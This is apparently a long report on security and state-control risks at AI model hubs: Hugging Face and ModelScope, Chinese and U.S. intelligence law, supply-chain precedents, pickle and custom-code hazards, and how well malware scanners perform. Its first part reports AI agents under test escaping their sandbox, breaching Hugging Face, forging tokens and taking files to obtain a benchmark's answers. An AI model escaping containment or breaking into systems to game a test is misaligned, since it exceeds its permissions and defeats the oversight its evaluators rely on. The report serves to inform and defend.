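Users also depend on the host to keep intruders out. In 2024 Hugging Face found that someone had gained unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications. According to Dataconomy (2024), the company suspected that the intruder had reached some of the credentials developers stored there, and it cancelled login tokens as a precaution. Intruders gained much greater access in July 2026.

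They were the same group of AI agents that had tampered with OpenAI's mirror. OpenAI was running two of its models through ExploitGym, which tests how well AI can find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped their closed test environment through another flaw in Artifactory. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers and set out to get them.

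At first the agents could act only as uploaders. On July 10 an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that those accounts could upload files. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset designed to exploit the servers that automatically read new datasets. When those servers processed it, they returned private information, including credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems. The agents then found a second flaw that let them run commands on the servers. Less than 13 hours after first running commands on one server, they had administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of connected computers).

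According to OpenAI's report, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used signing material from Hugging Face's systems to forge an access token, then used the token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. A better password would not have protected the user, because the forged token relied on the host's own secrets. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) described the incident as a "platform-level compromise".

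Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company's defences had blocked 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and keys, although the agents still opened one file that held 136 keys. Hugging Face's monitoring tools also produced warnings during the attack, but the company did not connect them in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze.

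### Were public models or datasets altered?

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, and said the company had checked its published software packages and found them clean. Hugging Face gave a more detailed account on July 27. In a summary reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test, and that no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

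OpenAI's account describes no altered models either, but it does show that the agents wrote to public dataset repositories. They used one to send commands to the servers they controlled, whose software checked for new ones every five seconds. They used another to store a private archive, which they had encrypted and split into five parts. Neither company reports that the agents corrupted a model or dataset that other people were using.

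The agents also got into the code that Hugging Face builds its software from. They changed a private code repository, proposed the change for inclusion and triggered the system that automatically tests new code. Hugging Face's review, as noze summarises it, found no unauthorised changes or branches, which seems to contradict OpenAI's later report. Dubach's more careful wording, that no unauthorised change reached the software Hugging Face released, probably explains the difference. OpenAI likewise says that the proposal was closed and its branch deleted before anyone could merge or release the code. Dubach warns that this does not prove the agents were unable to make changes, since they had obtained write permissions.

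The evidence is strongest for the released software. Hugging Face checked its packages and container images, and they matched their expected hashes. For the models and datasets, the company says in its disclosure only that it found no sign of tampering, and does not explain how it checked. Outside forensic specialists helped the company, but noze points out that the detailed timeline is still the victim's own account and has not been independently confirmed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how the agents behaved at OpenAI and did not set out to audit Hugging Face's files.

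The agents also had little reason to alter anyone's model. Both companies say the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and planting something harmful in a popular model would not have helped with that. This makes the companies' finding more plausible, but it is little evidence of how well the hub would have resisted an intruder trying to alter models. OpenAI's report doesn't establish whether someone with a forged token could have replaced a user's files as well as read them.

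Schneier suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Hugging Face and the company whose agents broke into it were both American, and neither intended the intrusion. Hugging Face's users had no way of knowing about it until July 16, five days after the agents first ran commands on its servers.

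## How a state could direct or exploit a platform

A government that wanted to reach a hub's users could order the host to help, or it could press the host informally, perhaps through an ownership stake or the threat of an inspection. It could also infiltrate the hub without the host's knowledge. Finally, it could bypass the hub and attack users' computers directly if it learned of a flaw in popular software before anyone had fixed it. Public debate about Chinese platforms is mostly about legal orders, but most known attacks on ordinary software involved infiltration.

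### Orders under Chinese law

Critics of Chinese platforms usually start with Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Other powers in the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) would also matter to a host. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand the help they need. Article 17 allows their staff to requisition communications equipment and premises, and to install equipment of their own. Article 28 allows up to 15 days' detention for obstructing lawful intelligence work, and prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Article 41 of China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023) separately requires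 internet service providers to assist espionage investigations.

None of these provisions mentions changing a file, and specialists disagree about whether the duty to "assist" is broad enough to cover it.

Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, interprets the law broadly. Earlier security laws mainly called on citizens to prevent spying on China, whereas this one obliges them to help China gather intelligence. It doesn't define "intelligence work", and the purposes it gives for that work extend to economic and social development. It includes no explicit right to refuse, and because it doesn't define obstruction, the authorities might treat a refusal as a crime.

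Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, argued in 2024 that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law may never have been meant to make people take an active part in collecting intelligence. The law punishes obstruction but not a failure to help. Article 7 requires help only "in accordance with law", which could include China's privacy law. Article 11, the clearest guide to what the agencies should collect, concerns foreign-linked conduct that endangers national security. On this reading, an order to send an altered model to a foreign bank would be hard to justify by Article 7 alone.

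The drafting history doesn't settle whether companies must help. A draft from May 2017 listed "enterprises" among those who had to help, but the final version refers only to organisations and citizens. Tanner thought the drafters had been made to soften the law, though he doubted that companies would gain much from the change. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, read it as a deliberate choice to cover every type of organisation. Alibaba, which owns ModelScope, is an organisation in China on either reading.

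The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem. Even Daum accepted that a company could hardly resist a direct request from the security services. Carlsson argues that the law confirmed an existing practice, and that companies comply because the party-state has power over them and over the courts, not because of any particular statute. If so, repealing Article 7 would not make a Chinese host much more independent.

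Moving servers abroad might not help either. In Carlsson's reading, a Chinese parent company can instruct its subsidiaries anywhere to cooperate, while the law covers foreign companies' branches in China but not their parent companies. In 2018, Huawei submitted a Chinese law firm's opinion that its foreign subsidiaries fell outside the law, but Huawei had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The U.S. National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that Chinese security laws may also compel Chinese citizens who work for U.S. firms in China to assist intelligence efforts.

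Chinese law has some safeguards on paper. Intelligence agencies must respect people's rights, and anyone may report or sue them for abusing their powers. A draft of the Data Security Law also required "strict approval procedures" before agencies could obtain data from private companies, and DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China’s Draft Data Security Law* described this as a possible limit on Article 14. The final law of 2021 kept both the procedures and the companies' duty to cooperate. But the procedures govern access to data, not changes to files, and Tanner found no way in the intelligence law to suspend an improper demand while a company contests it.

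### Orders under U.S. law

American law also obliges companies to help with intelligence collection. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government can order communications companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners outside the United States and to keep that help secret. A special court approves the general procedures, but not each target. In 2024 Congress extended the law to more kinds of companies. The FBI can also demand basic customer records by letter, without asking a judge first, and usually forbids the company to tell the customer. The CLOUD Act of 2018 extends ordinary court orders for data to files that American companies store abroad.

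Hugging Face stores and transmits files for its users, so at least some of these powers probably apply to it. The government could use them to obtain private repositories or records of who downloaded which model. An attacker would need those records to pick a target for a substituted file, although disclosing them doesn't itself alter any files.

Sanctions give the U.S. government power over who can use a hub. The president can use emergency economic powers to prohibit dealings with a country, company or person, and a host that ignores the prohibition risks heavy penalties. The effects are usually public. GitHub, for example, told users about its restrictions in sanctioned countries, and in January 2021 it announced that it had a government licence to restore service in Iran.

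No U.S. statute clearly authorises an order to a hub to alter a publisher's model. The nearest test came in February 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to write a weakened version of its iPhone software so that the FBI could unlock an attacker's phone. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. Apple refused and publicly contested the order. The same month, a judge in Brooklyn refused to make Apple unlock a phone in a drug case. The FBI withdrew its request in March, having found another way into the attacker's phone, so no higher court ruled on the question.

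A 2003 ruling by a federal appeals court gives a hub only limited protection against an order to alter a model. The court rejected an order that made a company turn its in-car assistance system into a listening device, because the surveillance stopped the system from working for the customer. An altered model could go on working normally. The surveillance court might also have interpreted "assistance" broadly in a ruling that remains secret, so outsiders can't rule out such a power, though there is no public evidence that anyone has used it against a hub. Other democracies have written similar powers into law. For example, a 2018 Australian law lets the government require a company to help install software against a particular target, but not to build in a weakness that affects everyone.

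Both the Chinese and American governments can make a host assist with intelligence collection and keep quiet about it, and neither offers much protection to foreigners abroad, such as a user in Nairobi. The main difference is what the host can do after receiving a demand. Tanner observes that American companies and foundations have repeatedly gone to court over intelligence requests and the gag orders attached to them. No comparable lawsuit by a company in China appears to be public.

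American courts don't always side with the company, and disclosure can be slow. Yahoo challenged a surveillance order before a secret court and lost in 2008, while the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The details became public only in 2014. Still, the possibility of a lawsuit or a leak makes it riskier for the U.S. government to ask an American host for something the law doesn't clearly allow.

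### Gitee's closure of public code

Informal pressure rarely leaves a written record, so outsiders have to infer it from what a host does. In May 2022 Gitee announced that it would make its public code repositories private until it had reviewed them, and that new ones would need a manual review before publication. Its only explanation was that it had been "forced out of necessity", according to the South China Morning Post's *Gitee, China’s answer to GitHub, to review all code*. The site claimed 8 million users and more than 20 million projects at the time.

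No order to Gitee is public, but state pressure is the most likely explanation for the closure. It angered the programmers Gitee's business depended on, so the company would have had little reason to do it voluntarily, and Gitee's own wording suggests that it did not. The closure also came as the authorities were tightening online censorship.

The episode is evidence that a host can abruptly cut off access to other people's work, under apparent state pressure and without explanation. There appear to be no reports that anyone tampered with the code while it was private. Programmers could have detected tampering, because the system Gitee uses normally gives each contributor a full copy of a project and its history. Many of the projects were also copies from GitHub, where the originals remained available.

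Gitee couldn't hide the closure, and its users complained at once, whereas a host could keep a targeted swap quiet. The Gitee case therefore makes it more plausible that a Chinese host would give in to pressure, but provides little evidence about whether anyone has asked for tampering.

### Early knowledge of software flaws

Since September 2021, companies that supply software or network equipment in China have had to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The rules also forbid anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations or people other than the product's supplier. The stated aim is to get flaws fixed quickly, but the ministry also learns about many of them while users are still exposed.

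How the ministry uses the reports matters more than the duty to file them. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares reports with other bodies, including some connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The security ministry's hackers could learn of a flaw early through this sharing, but that doesn't prove they used any particular flaw because a company had reported it.

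Alibaba, which owns ModelScope, has already had trouble with the ministry over reporting. In November 2021 an engineer at its cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool that a vast number of programs use to record their activity. He told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains the tool, as security researchers normally do. The following month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't informed it promptly. The penalty was mild, but it made clear to Alibaba that the government expects to be told early.

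The same rules would presumably cover a flaw in ModelScope's client library or in any Chinese-made program that people use to run models. An intelligence agency could exploit such a flaw without tampering with any models or asking the host for anything, even against people who had only downloaded models from Hugging Face.

The United States has no general rule that companies must tell the government about unfixed flaws within days. Its agencies find or buy flaws themselves, and officials from several departments decide which to disclose to the manufacturer and which to keep for spying. The National Security Agency (NSA) kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the NSA's tool for exploiting it, and Russian military hackers used the tool in an attack within months. The US and Chinese governments therefore both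 know of flaws that ordinary users don't, but China's can draw on reports that companies must make.

### Precedents from ordinary software

States have reached their targets through trusted suppliers many times, though some well-known cases have no proven connection to a government. The table separates cases where a state's role is proven, cases that governments or researchers have attributed to a state, and cases where nobody has established who was responsible.

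| Case | Who did it | How it spread | How it was found | Strength of the link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crypto AG**, 1970–2018 | The CIA and, until 1993, German intelligence | The Swiss company they secretly owned sold weakened encryption machines | Journalists published a secret CIA history in 2020 | Proven |
| **Juniper**, 2012–2015 | Intruders whom analysts linked to China | Through the company's official software releases | Juniper reviewed its own code | Attributed |
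| **XcodeGhost**, 2015 | Unknown; someone apologised anonymously | Through an altered developer tool on a Chinese file-sharing service | Chinese developers raised the alarm, and Alibaba researchers analysed it | None; usually treated as criminal |
| **NotPetya**, 2017 | Russian military intelligence, according to the U.S. and British governments | Through updates to Ukrainian accounting software, then across networks | It destroyed data immediately | Attributed; the U.S. charged six officers in 2020 |
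| **GoldenSpy**, 2020 | Unknown | Alongside tax software that a Chinese bank told a foreign company to install | The security company Trustwave examined the customer's network | Suspected, not established |
| **Notepad++**, 2025 | Probably a Chinese state group, according to researchers | Intruders at the text editor's web host redirected selected users' updates | Several affected organisations noticed break-ins | Attributed by private researchers |

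The firmest evidence of a state's role comes from a Western case, Crypto AG. The CIA and its German partner bought the company through a front, and it then sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. Some friendly countries got more secure versions, and others got weakened ones. Customers were sometimes suspicious, but the operation continued for decades. It is the closest precedent for a host that cooperates with a state, although Crypto AG's customers didn't know who owned it, whereas anyone who downloads from ModelScope can find out that it belongs to Alibaba.

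XcodeGhost is a closer match for an untrustworthy mirror. Developers use Apple's Xcode program to write iPhone apps. Downloads from Apple were slow in China, so some developers used copies from Baidu's file-sharing service, and at least one of those copies inserted hidden code into the apps built with it. The apps, including a version of the messaging service WeChat, then passed Apple's review. According to Apple emails that emerged in a later lawsuit, 128 million customers were affected. Nothing suggests that Baidu altered the file, and no government has been shown to be involved. But documents that The Intercept published six months before XcodeGhost was discovered described a presentation on a doctored version of Xcode at a CIA-sponsored conference.

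The Juniper intruders made a subtler change than the hidden password. Lohn says they altered how the equipment generated a random number for encryption, which let them decrypt traffic. The method they altered, Dual EC, came from the NSA, and cryptographers had long suspected the agency of building a secret weakness into it. If they were right, one state's backdoor made it easier for another state to install its own. Lohn also mentions operations attributed to China that went through network-management software, a computer clean-up tool and video games.

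The GoldenSpy case shows how hard it can be to establish whether a government is responsible for suspicious software. It involved tax software from a subsidiary of Aisino, a state-controlled company. About two hours after a user installed the tax software, a second program arrived that could run any code with full control of the computer, and it remained if the user removed the tax software. After Trustwave published its findings, someone used the same update channel to send a tool that deleted the program and its traces, apparently to hide evidence. Trustwave could not establish who had ordered the program or whether it had stolen anything, so state control of the supplier is grounds only for suspicion.

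NotPetya shows that attackers can lose control of how far an attack spreads. They distributed it through accounting software that businesses in Ukraine used, but the malware also carried the EternalBlue exploit and reached multinational companies such as the shipping group Maersk. It became the most costly cyberattack up to that time. A model file wouldn't ordinarily spread by itself, though people could copy it to other hubs or build new models on it.

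The Notepad++ attack most closely resembles the targeted swap a hub could make. For about six months, intruders who had compromised the program's web host could send malicious updates to chosen users while everyone else received the genuine ones. The developer didn't write the malicious updates, and there is no sign that the web host cooperated. The attack worked partly because older versions of the program didn't check updates strictly enough.

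In most of these cases the distributor was also a victim. This weakens any argument based on ownership or nationality alone, because a government can exploit a company in a rival country by breaking into it. Chinese state hackers could compromise an American host, for example, even though the host is outside the reach of China's National Intelligence Law.

### No known case, and the incentive to avoid one

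There appears to be no publicly documented case of a government-backed hub, in China or elsewhere, distributing a model or dataset that the host or its government had tampered with. The same is true of ModelScope, however one classifies its ties to the state. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, argues that Chinese models are a supply-chain danger because their developers must obey the National Intelligence Law, but gives no example of the state altering a model. His evidence of intelligence collection concerns services that send users' questions to servers in China. A downloaded model run on the user's own computer doesn't ordinarily send anything there.

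One possible reason is that China would have a lot to lose. According to Fedasiuk, Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent by the end of 2025. A single proven case of tampering could drive away many of those users, including governments that had built on the models. The hubs could also lose developers. China Policy warns that even heavy paperwork can push them elsewhere, and an altered model would give them a much stronger reason to leave.

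The intelligence law has already eroded some trust in Chinese companies without any such discovery. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, argues that Article 7 led foreign targets of Chinese espionage to scrutinise Chinese companies and citizens in general. Beijing might be anxious not to confirm the suspicion, or it might conclude that much of the damage has already been done. It passed the law knowing that foreigners would read it, which suggests it may accept some loss of trust.

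Fear of discovery also does less to deter targeted swaps, because they are harder to detect and a host that was caught could blame an intruder. Crypto AG's owners had good reason to protect its reputation, and they did so by controlling who received the weakened machines. A government at war might care even less about a platform's reputation, since it could value one successful attack more than years of future downloads.

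The incentive also differs between hubs. Most foreigners seem to get Chinese models from Hugging Face, so China would lose fewer foreign users from a scandal at ModelScope than from one about Qwen itself. A ModelScope scandal would mainly hurt Chinese developers, whom the state also has reasons to protect. An intelligence agency with foreign targets would reach relatively few of them through ModelScope, with a high risk of embarrassment if the operation failed.

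A state might prefer to tamper with a rival's platform because it would not be risking its own platform's reputation. A Chinese agency that secretly altered a file on Hugging Face could reach many more foreigners than through a Chinese platform, and much of the blame would fall on an American company. An American agency might infiltrate ModelScope to reach users in China for the same reasons.

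## Malicious code in model files, and how well platforms screen for it

An attacker with an ordinary account can upload a model with a program hidden in it, without help from a government or the hub's host. The program runs on the computer of anyone who loads the model. Some hubs scan uploads for such programs, but others apparently don't. The scanners miss some malicious files and flag many harmless ones.

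### Why loading a model can run a program

Most AI developers work in Python, a programming language with a built-in tool called pickle for saving objects to a file. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Some of these instructions tell Python to call a function, and the file supplies both the function's name and its inputs. Legitimate model files need these calls to rebuild the structures that hold the model's weights, but an attacker can name a function that starts another program. Python follows the instructions as it reads the file, so the damage can happen before the user runs the model, which may then work normally.

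Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* repeats the standard advice not to open pickle files from untrusted sources, but acknowledges that pickle "isn’t going anywhere soon". The AI programming tool PyTorch uses pickle by default. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) also attributes the continuing danger to pickle's wide use in the major tools. PyTorch offers a restricted mode that accepts only numbers and a few simple types, which protects users whose software turns it on.

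The other route is the publisher's own code, which the user allows to run by turning on trust_remote_code. Publishers include such code when a model has a new design that the standard libraries can't run. Siddiq and colleagues give the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example. Once allowed, the code has the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts.

Developers don't always understand what the setting permits. Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 online discussions among developers and found that many thought the setting only let the library read descriptive information about the model. Others thought requesting a fixed version turned the setting on automatically. People tend to post when something has gone wrong, so the discussions can't show how common these mistakes are among all users.

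### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Safetensors is a file format designed to avoid pickle's problem. According to the security company Checkmarx, a safetensors file consists of a text header that describes the weights, followed by the weights themselves, and software can read it without running any code from the file. A publisher who wants to hide a program therefore has to put it somewhere else.

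The safetensors format can't show whether the weights contain hidden behaviour, and the weights still need code to run them. For common model designs, that code comes from a standard library, but for unusual ones it may come from the publisher, so the user again has to decide whether to trust it. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that all formats that store only weights move the trust problem to the code. If a repository offers the same weights in both safetensors and pickle, safety also depends on which copy the user's software loads.

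Other formats avoid pickle but try to save the complete model, including its design. Digregorio and colleagues examined two that describe the model in structured text, from the Python tools Keras and Skops. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a specially made file run code when a user loaded it. The developers have since fixed all six. Google's security team told the researchers that a fully safe loading mode wasn't really possible in Python, because "models are code".

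Users seem to trust safe modes for loading models more than Google does. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 people who had worked with shared models two versions of a loading command, which differed only in whether Keras's "safe mode" was on. With it on, their average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 on a ten-point scale, and the number worried about a file running code fell from 44 to 8.

Flaws in client libraries can also let attackers run code. GitLab's *ModelScope is vulnerable to arbitrary code injection via a crafted module* describes a flaw in version 1.25.0 of ModelScope's software that an attacker could exploit through a configuration file.

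### Custom code on five hubs

Siddiq and colleagues measured how often models come with custom code and how well written that code is. They covered Hugging Face, the Chinese hubs ModelScope and OpenCSG, and two much smaller collections, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. They collected 128,487 Python files from repositories with custom code and kept the 67,009 that could run when someone loads a model.

They then ran four automated tools on the files. Bandit looks for risky practices in Python code, Semgrep for known patterns of unsafe code, and CodeQL for weaknesses in how data moves through a program. YARA searches for signatures, sequences of characters or bytes found in known malware and other kinds of file. The last four columns of the table give the share of repositories with custom code in which each tool reported at least one problem.

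| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% | 6.98% |
| **ModelScope** | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% | 6.26% |
| **OpenCSG** | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% | 0.39% |
| **OpenMMLab** | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.00% | 12.50% | None | 75.00% |
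| **PyTorch Hub** | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.15% | 38.46% | None | 11.53% |

Custom code is rare on the three large hubs, but about 46,000 repositories still have it. The study's count for ModelScope is less than half the figure the city of Hangzhou reported in January 2026, so the study's percentages may not hold for the whole hub.

The last four columns mostly count weaknesses (mistakes or careless habits that an attacker might be able to use) rather than malware (code written to do harm). Between 73 and 82 percent of Bandit's findings on the large hubs concerned "assert", a usually harmless command that programmers use to check their assumptions. More than 95 percent of CodeQL's alerts were the same warning, that an attacker might be able to work out a secret from how long a comparison takes.

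Semgrep's results are more worrying because most of the weaknesses it classified on the large hubs involved unsafe ways of loading files, including pickle. But programmers can easily write such code without malicious intent.

YARA is the only one of the four tools that looks for malware, and most of its matches were clearly not malware: 83 percent of those on Hugging Face and 86 percent on ModelScope were for a file format used in 3D design. Siddiq and colleagues concluded that YARA had not produced clear evidence of malware. They also tried four scanners built to find malicious files, and none flagged any of the code that runs when a model loads.

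Which of the three large hubs looks worst depends on the tool. Bandit ranks OpenCSG worst by a wide margin, Semgrep ranks ModelScope worst, and CodeQL and YARA rank Hugging Face worst by a small margin. Someone could therefore cite a single tool's results to call any of the three unsafe. These rankings cover only repositories with custom code. Across all repositories, ModelScope has a higher rate than Hugging Face on all four tools, largely because custom code is more common on ModelScope.

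Nearly two-thirds of OpenCSG's repositories with custom code appeared in August 2024, after the hub added a feature for copying models from other sites. Much of the weak code that the tools found there may therefore have come from publishers who never used OpenCSG.

### Which hubs scan uploads

Siddiq and colleagues also compared the hubs' safeguards as of October 2025, using official documentation and, where it was public, the hubs' own code.

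| Hub | Who can publish | Automated scanning | Warning about custom code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | Anyone | On every upload | On the website |
| **ModelScope** | Anyone | None documented | Only after download |
| **OpenCSG** | Anyone, with optional moderation | None documented | None documented |
| **OpenMMLab** | Contributors whose code the maintainers approve | None documented | None documented |
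| **PyTorch Hub** | Anyone | None documented | A prompt when loading |

Hugging Face runs several scanners. ClamAV looks for ordinary malware, PickleScan for dangerous functions in pickle files, and TruffleHog for passwords that publishers left in by mistake. Hugging Face also uses scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. None of the five hubs isolates custom code from the rest of the user's computer when a model loads.

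There appears to be no public evidence that ModelScope or OpenCSG has added automated scanning since October 2025. Either could have done so without announcing it, and a hub with "none documented" may still have had some checks.

Some American hubs don't document any scanning either. Digregorio and colleagues examined a different group of five hubs, all run from the United States: Hugging Face, Kaggle, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub. Again, only Hugging Face documented any scanning. Google's Kaggle relied on standard file formats and on the isolation of its own cloud service, but that isolation doesn't protect someone who downloads a model and runs it elsewhere.

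Hugging Face's labels can also be wrong. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded test files that exploited the flaws they had found, which had been public for several weeks. Two of the files were in a format that none of the scanners supported, and Hugging Face labelled both "Safe". It also labelled some harmless files "Unsafe", because it displays the most severe result from any scanner. Of the 53 people in the survey, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners.

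### Scanning protects against uploaders, not the host

A hub's scanners check what publishers upload, but they can't protect users from the host, which runs the scanners and displays the results. A host could replace a file after the scan and leave the "Safe" label in place. It could also send an altered file to a single user, such as a bank, which would see the same label as everyone else.

Hugging Face's documented scanning is therefore a good reason to think it protects users from malicious uploaders better than ModelScope does. The scanning is not evidence about whether either company or its government would tamper with a file.

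A user who scans a file after downloading it is checking the copy they received, so the scan might catch malicious code whether the publisher or the host added it. But the scan would miss a change the host made only to the weights, because it looks only for code.

Scanning also carries some risk for the host, which has to process files from strangers. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face through servers that automatically read new datasets.

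### How much malware the scanners catch

Most scanners inspect a file without running it and compare the functions it calls with a list of dangerous ones. They miss malicious files if the list is incomplete or they can't read the format. They also flag some harmless files, because legitimate models sometimes use the same functions.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, a system that loads each model on an isolated machine, gives it a sample input and records its operating system requests, such as opening files or connecting to the internet. ModelShield compares these actions with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. A model that reads a password file and sends the contents to an outside address would match a pattern, but one that contains a suspicious function and never uses it to do harm would not.

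Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 105,000 models from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, all uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026. It found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face and none on the other two hubs.

The researchers describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was presented as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2 but was a tiny file that gave an outsider control of the user's computer. It had been on Hugging Face for three days and had 108 downloads, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the researchers' report. The second collected information about the computer and sent it to outside addresses. The remaining 39 also did things a model shouldn't do, most often starting other programs, but some may have been security researchers' experiments.

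Ali and Case then tested four existing scanners on the same 41 models, and all of them on an older collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models.

| Scanner | Found among the 41 from Hugging Face | Found among the 84 in the older collection | False alarms among 252 harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ModelScan** | 12 (29%) | 75 (89%) | 16 |
| **PickleScan** | 23 (56%) | 79 (94%) | 16 |
| **Fickling** | 33 (80%) | 2 (2%) | 252 |
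| **ModelAudit** | 38 (93%) | 82 (98%) | 91 |
| **ModelShield** | 41 (100%) | 47 (56%) | 0 |

The first column favours ModelShield because ModelShield itself found the 41 models. The other scanners' rates there are shares of ModelShield's finds, not of all the malware on Hugging Face. To find models ModelShield had missed, Ali and Case ran the four scanners on a sample of 10,000. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, but a manual check confirmed only 8 as malicious. ModelShield had caught 5 of those 8. The sample is too small for a precise rate, but it shows that ModelShield misses some malicious models and that about 99 percent of the other scanners' alarms were false.

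Results also depend heavily on the test collection. Trail of Bits's Fickling found 80 percent of the malicious models in one collection but 2 percent in the other, where it had trouble reading the files. ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious models in the older collection, but 23 of those 37 did no harm when run, including 16 that only printed text on the screen. Whether a scanner should flag a model that could have done harm but didn't depends partly on how "malicious" is defined, and a cautious host might well want to flag it.

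PickleBall, the project that assembled the older collection, instead allows only the functions that a model is known to need and blocks everything else. It blocked all 84 malicious models, but also 51 of the 252 harmless ones, so a hub that used it on every upload would frustrate many legitimate publishers.

Running each model takes longer than reading the file, but probably not too long for a large hub. ModelShield needed about 12 seconds for a typical model, and Ali and Case estimate that one copy of the system could check nearly 4,900 a day. Its main limitation is that it detects only what a model does during the test. Malicious code that waits for a particular date or input could pass, so Ali and Case recommend also using scanners that read the file.

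### What finding none on ModelScope can show

ModelShield found no malicious models among the 30,000 it checked on ModelScope. If they had been as common there as on Hugging Face, it should have found about 12. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, so ModelScope probably had a lower rate in those six weeks. This conclusion is less certain because one person may upload several malicious models at once.

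That doesn't mean ModelScope is better protected. Ali and Case describe Hugging Face as the hub that both attackers and security researchers target most. Attackers who want many victims have reason to go where most of the users are. If some of the 41 were researchers' experiments, they would raise Hugging Face's count without making its users much less safe. ModelScope might also remove malicious uploads quickly without saying so.

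The comparison shows very little about serious malware. Hugging Face had two cases among 105,000 models. At the same rate, 30,000 models on ModelScope would contain fewer than one, so finding none is roughly the expected result even if the risk is the same.

The result also provides no evidence about what ModelScope might do as a host, because ModelShield examined only the copies ModelScope sent to the researchers.

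Malicious uploads to Hugging Face have continued. By August 19, Ali and Case had scanned another 224,164 models there and found 105 more malicious ones, or about one in 2,100. They again classed two as real-world malware. *Models Are Codes* (2024), by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, had found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. The two studies' methods differ too much to show that the problem has grown, but both suggest that malicious models are a very small share of those on the hub.

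### How flagged models spread into other software

A malicious or risky model does little harm if nobody loads it, so Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied what happens to models after a scanner flags them. They searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models listed in Protect AI's database as of January 2026.

Of the models, 3,757, or 22.1 percent, appeared in at least one project. Their names appeared 21,313 times across 5,040 code repositories. The most common was a small test model from Hugging Face itself, which developers mostly use for automatic checks of their software. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 applications on Hugging Face Spaces.

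By April 2025, Protect AI had flagged unsafe or suspicious content in 51,700 models, far more than anyone has confirmed to be malicious. A flag means that the model contains something risky, and most flagged models are probably not malicious. The 5,040 repositories are best understood as places where a malicious model could do harm, since nobody has shown that they contain one.

Nguyen and colleagues also studied how developers load these models, using 1,156 Python files. None of the recurring patterns they identified in the code included a step to check a model's hash or origin. They then examined 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that might trigger the problem. In 553 of them, nothing in the code would have prevented it. About half of these used a loading command with no protection against malicious pickle files, and nearly all the rest left an available protection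 off. In 48 places, the developer explicitly turned on trust_remote_code.

Part of the reason may be that the warnings don't reach the people who need them. Hugging Face shows a flag on the model's page, but a developer whose program downloads the model by name may never visit that page. For ordinary software packages, tools can check a project's code and warn the developer about known problems, but Nguyen and colleagues found nothing equally mature for AI models.

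The problem can also pass from one model to another. Developers had built 419 new models from 136 of the flagged ones, and the new models had been downloaded nearly 23,000 times in total. One flagged model, a small one that judges whether a text is positive or negative, had been downloaded more than 655,000 times and appeared in 449 code repositories. Of the 24 models built on it, only 4 had switched to safetensors. The rest kept the older format, and scanners had not checked most of the 24. All 24 would still be available if Hugging Face removed the original.

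## Hidden behaviour planted through weights and training data

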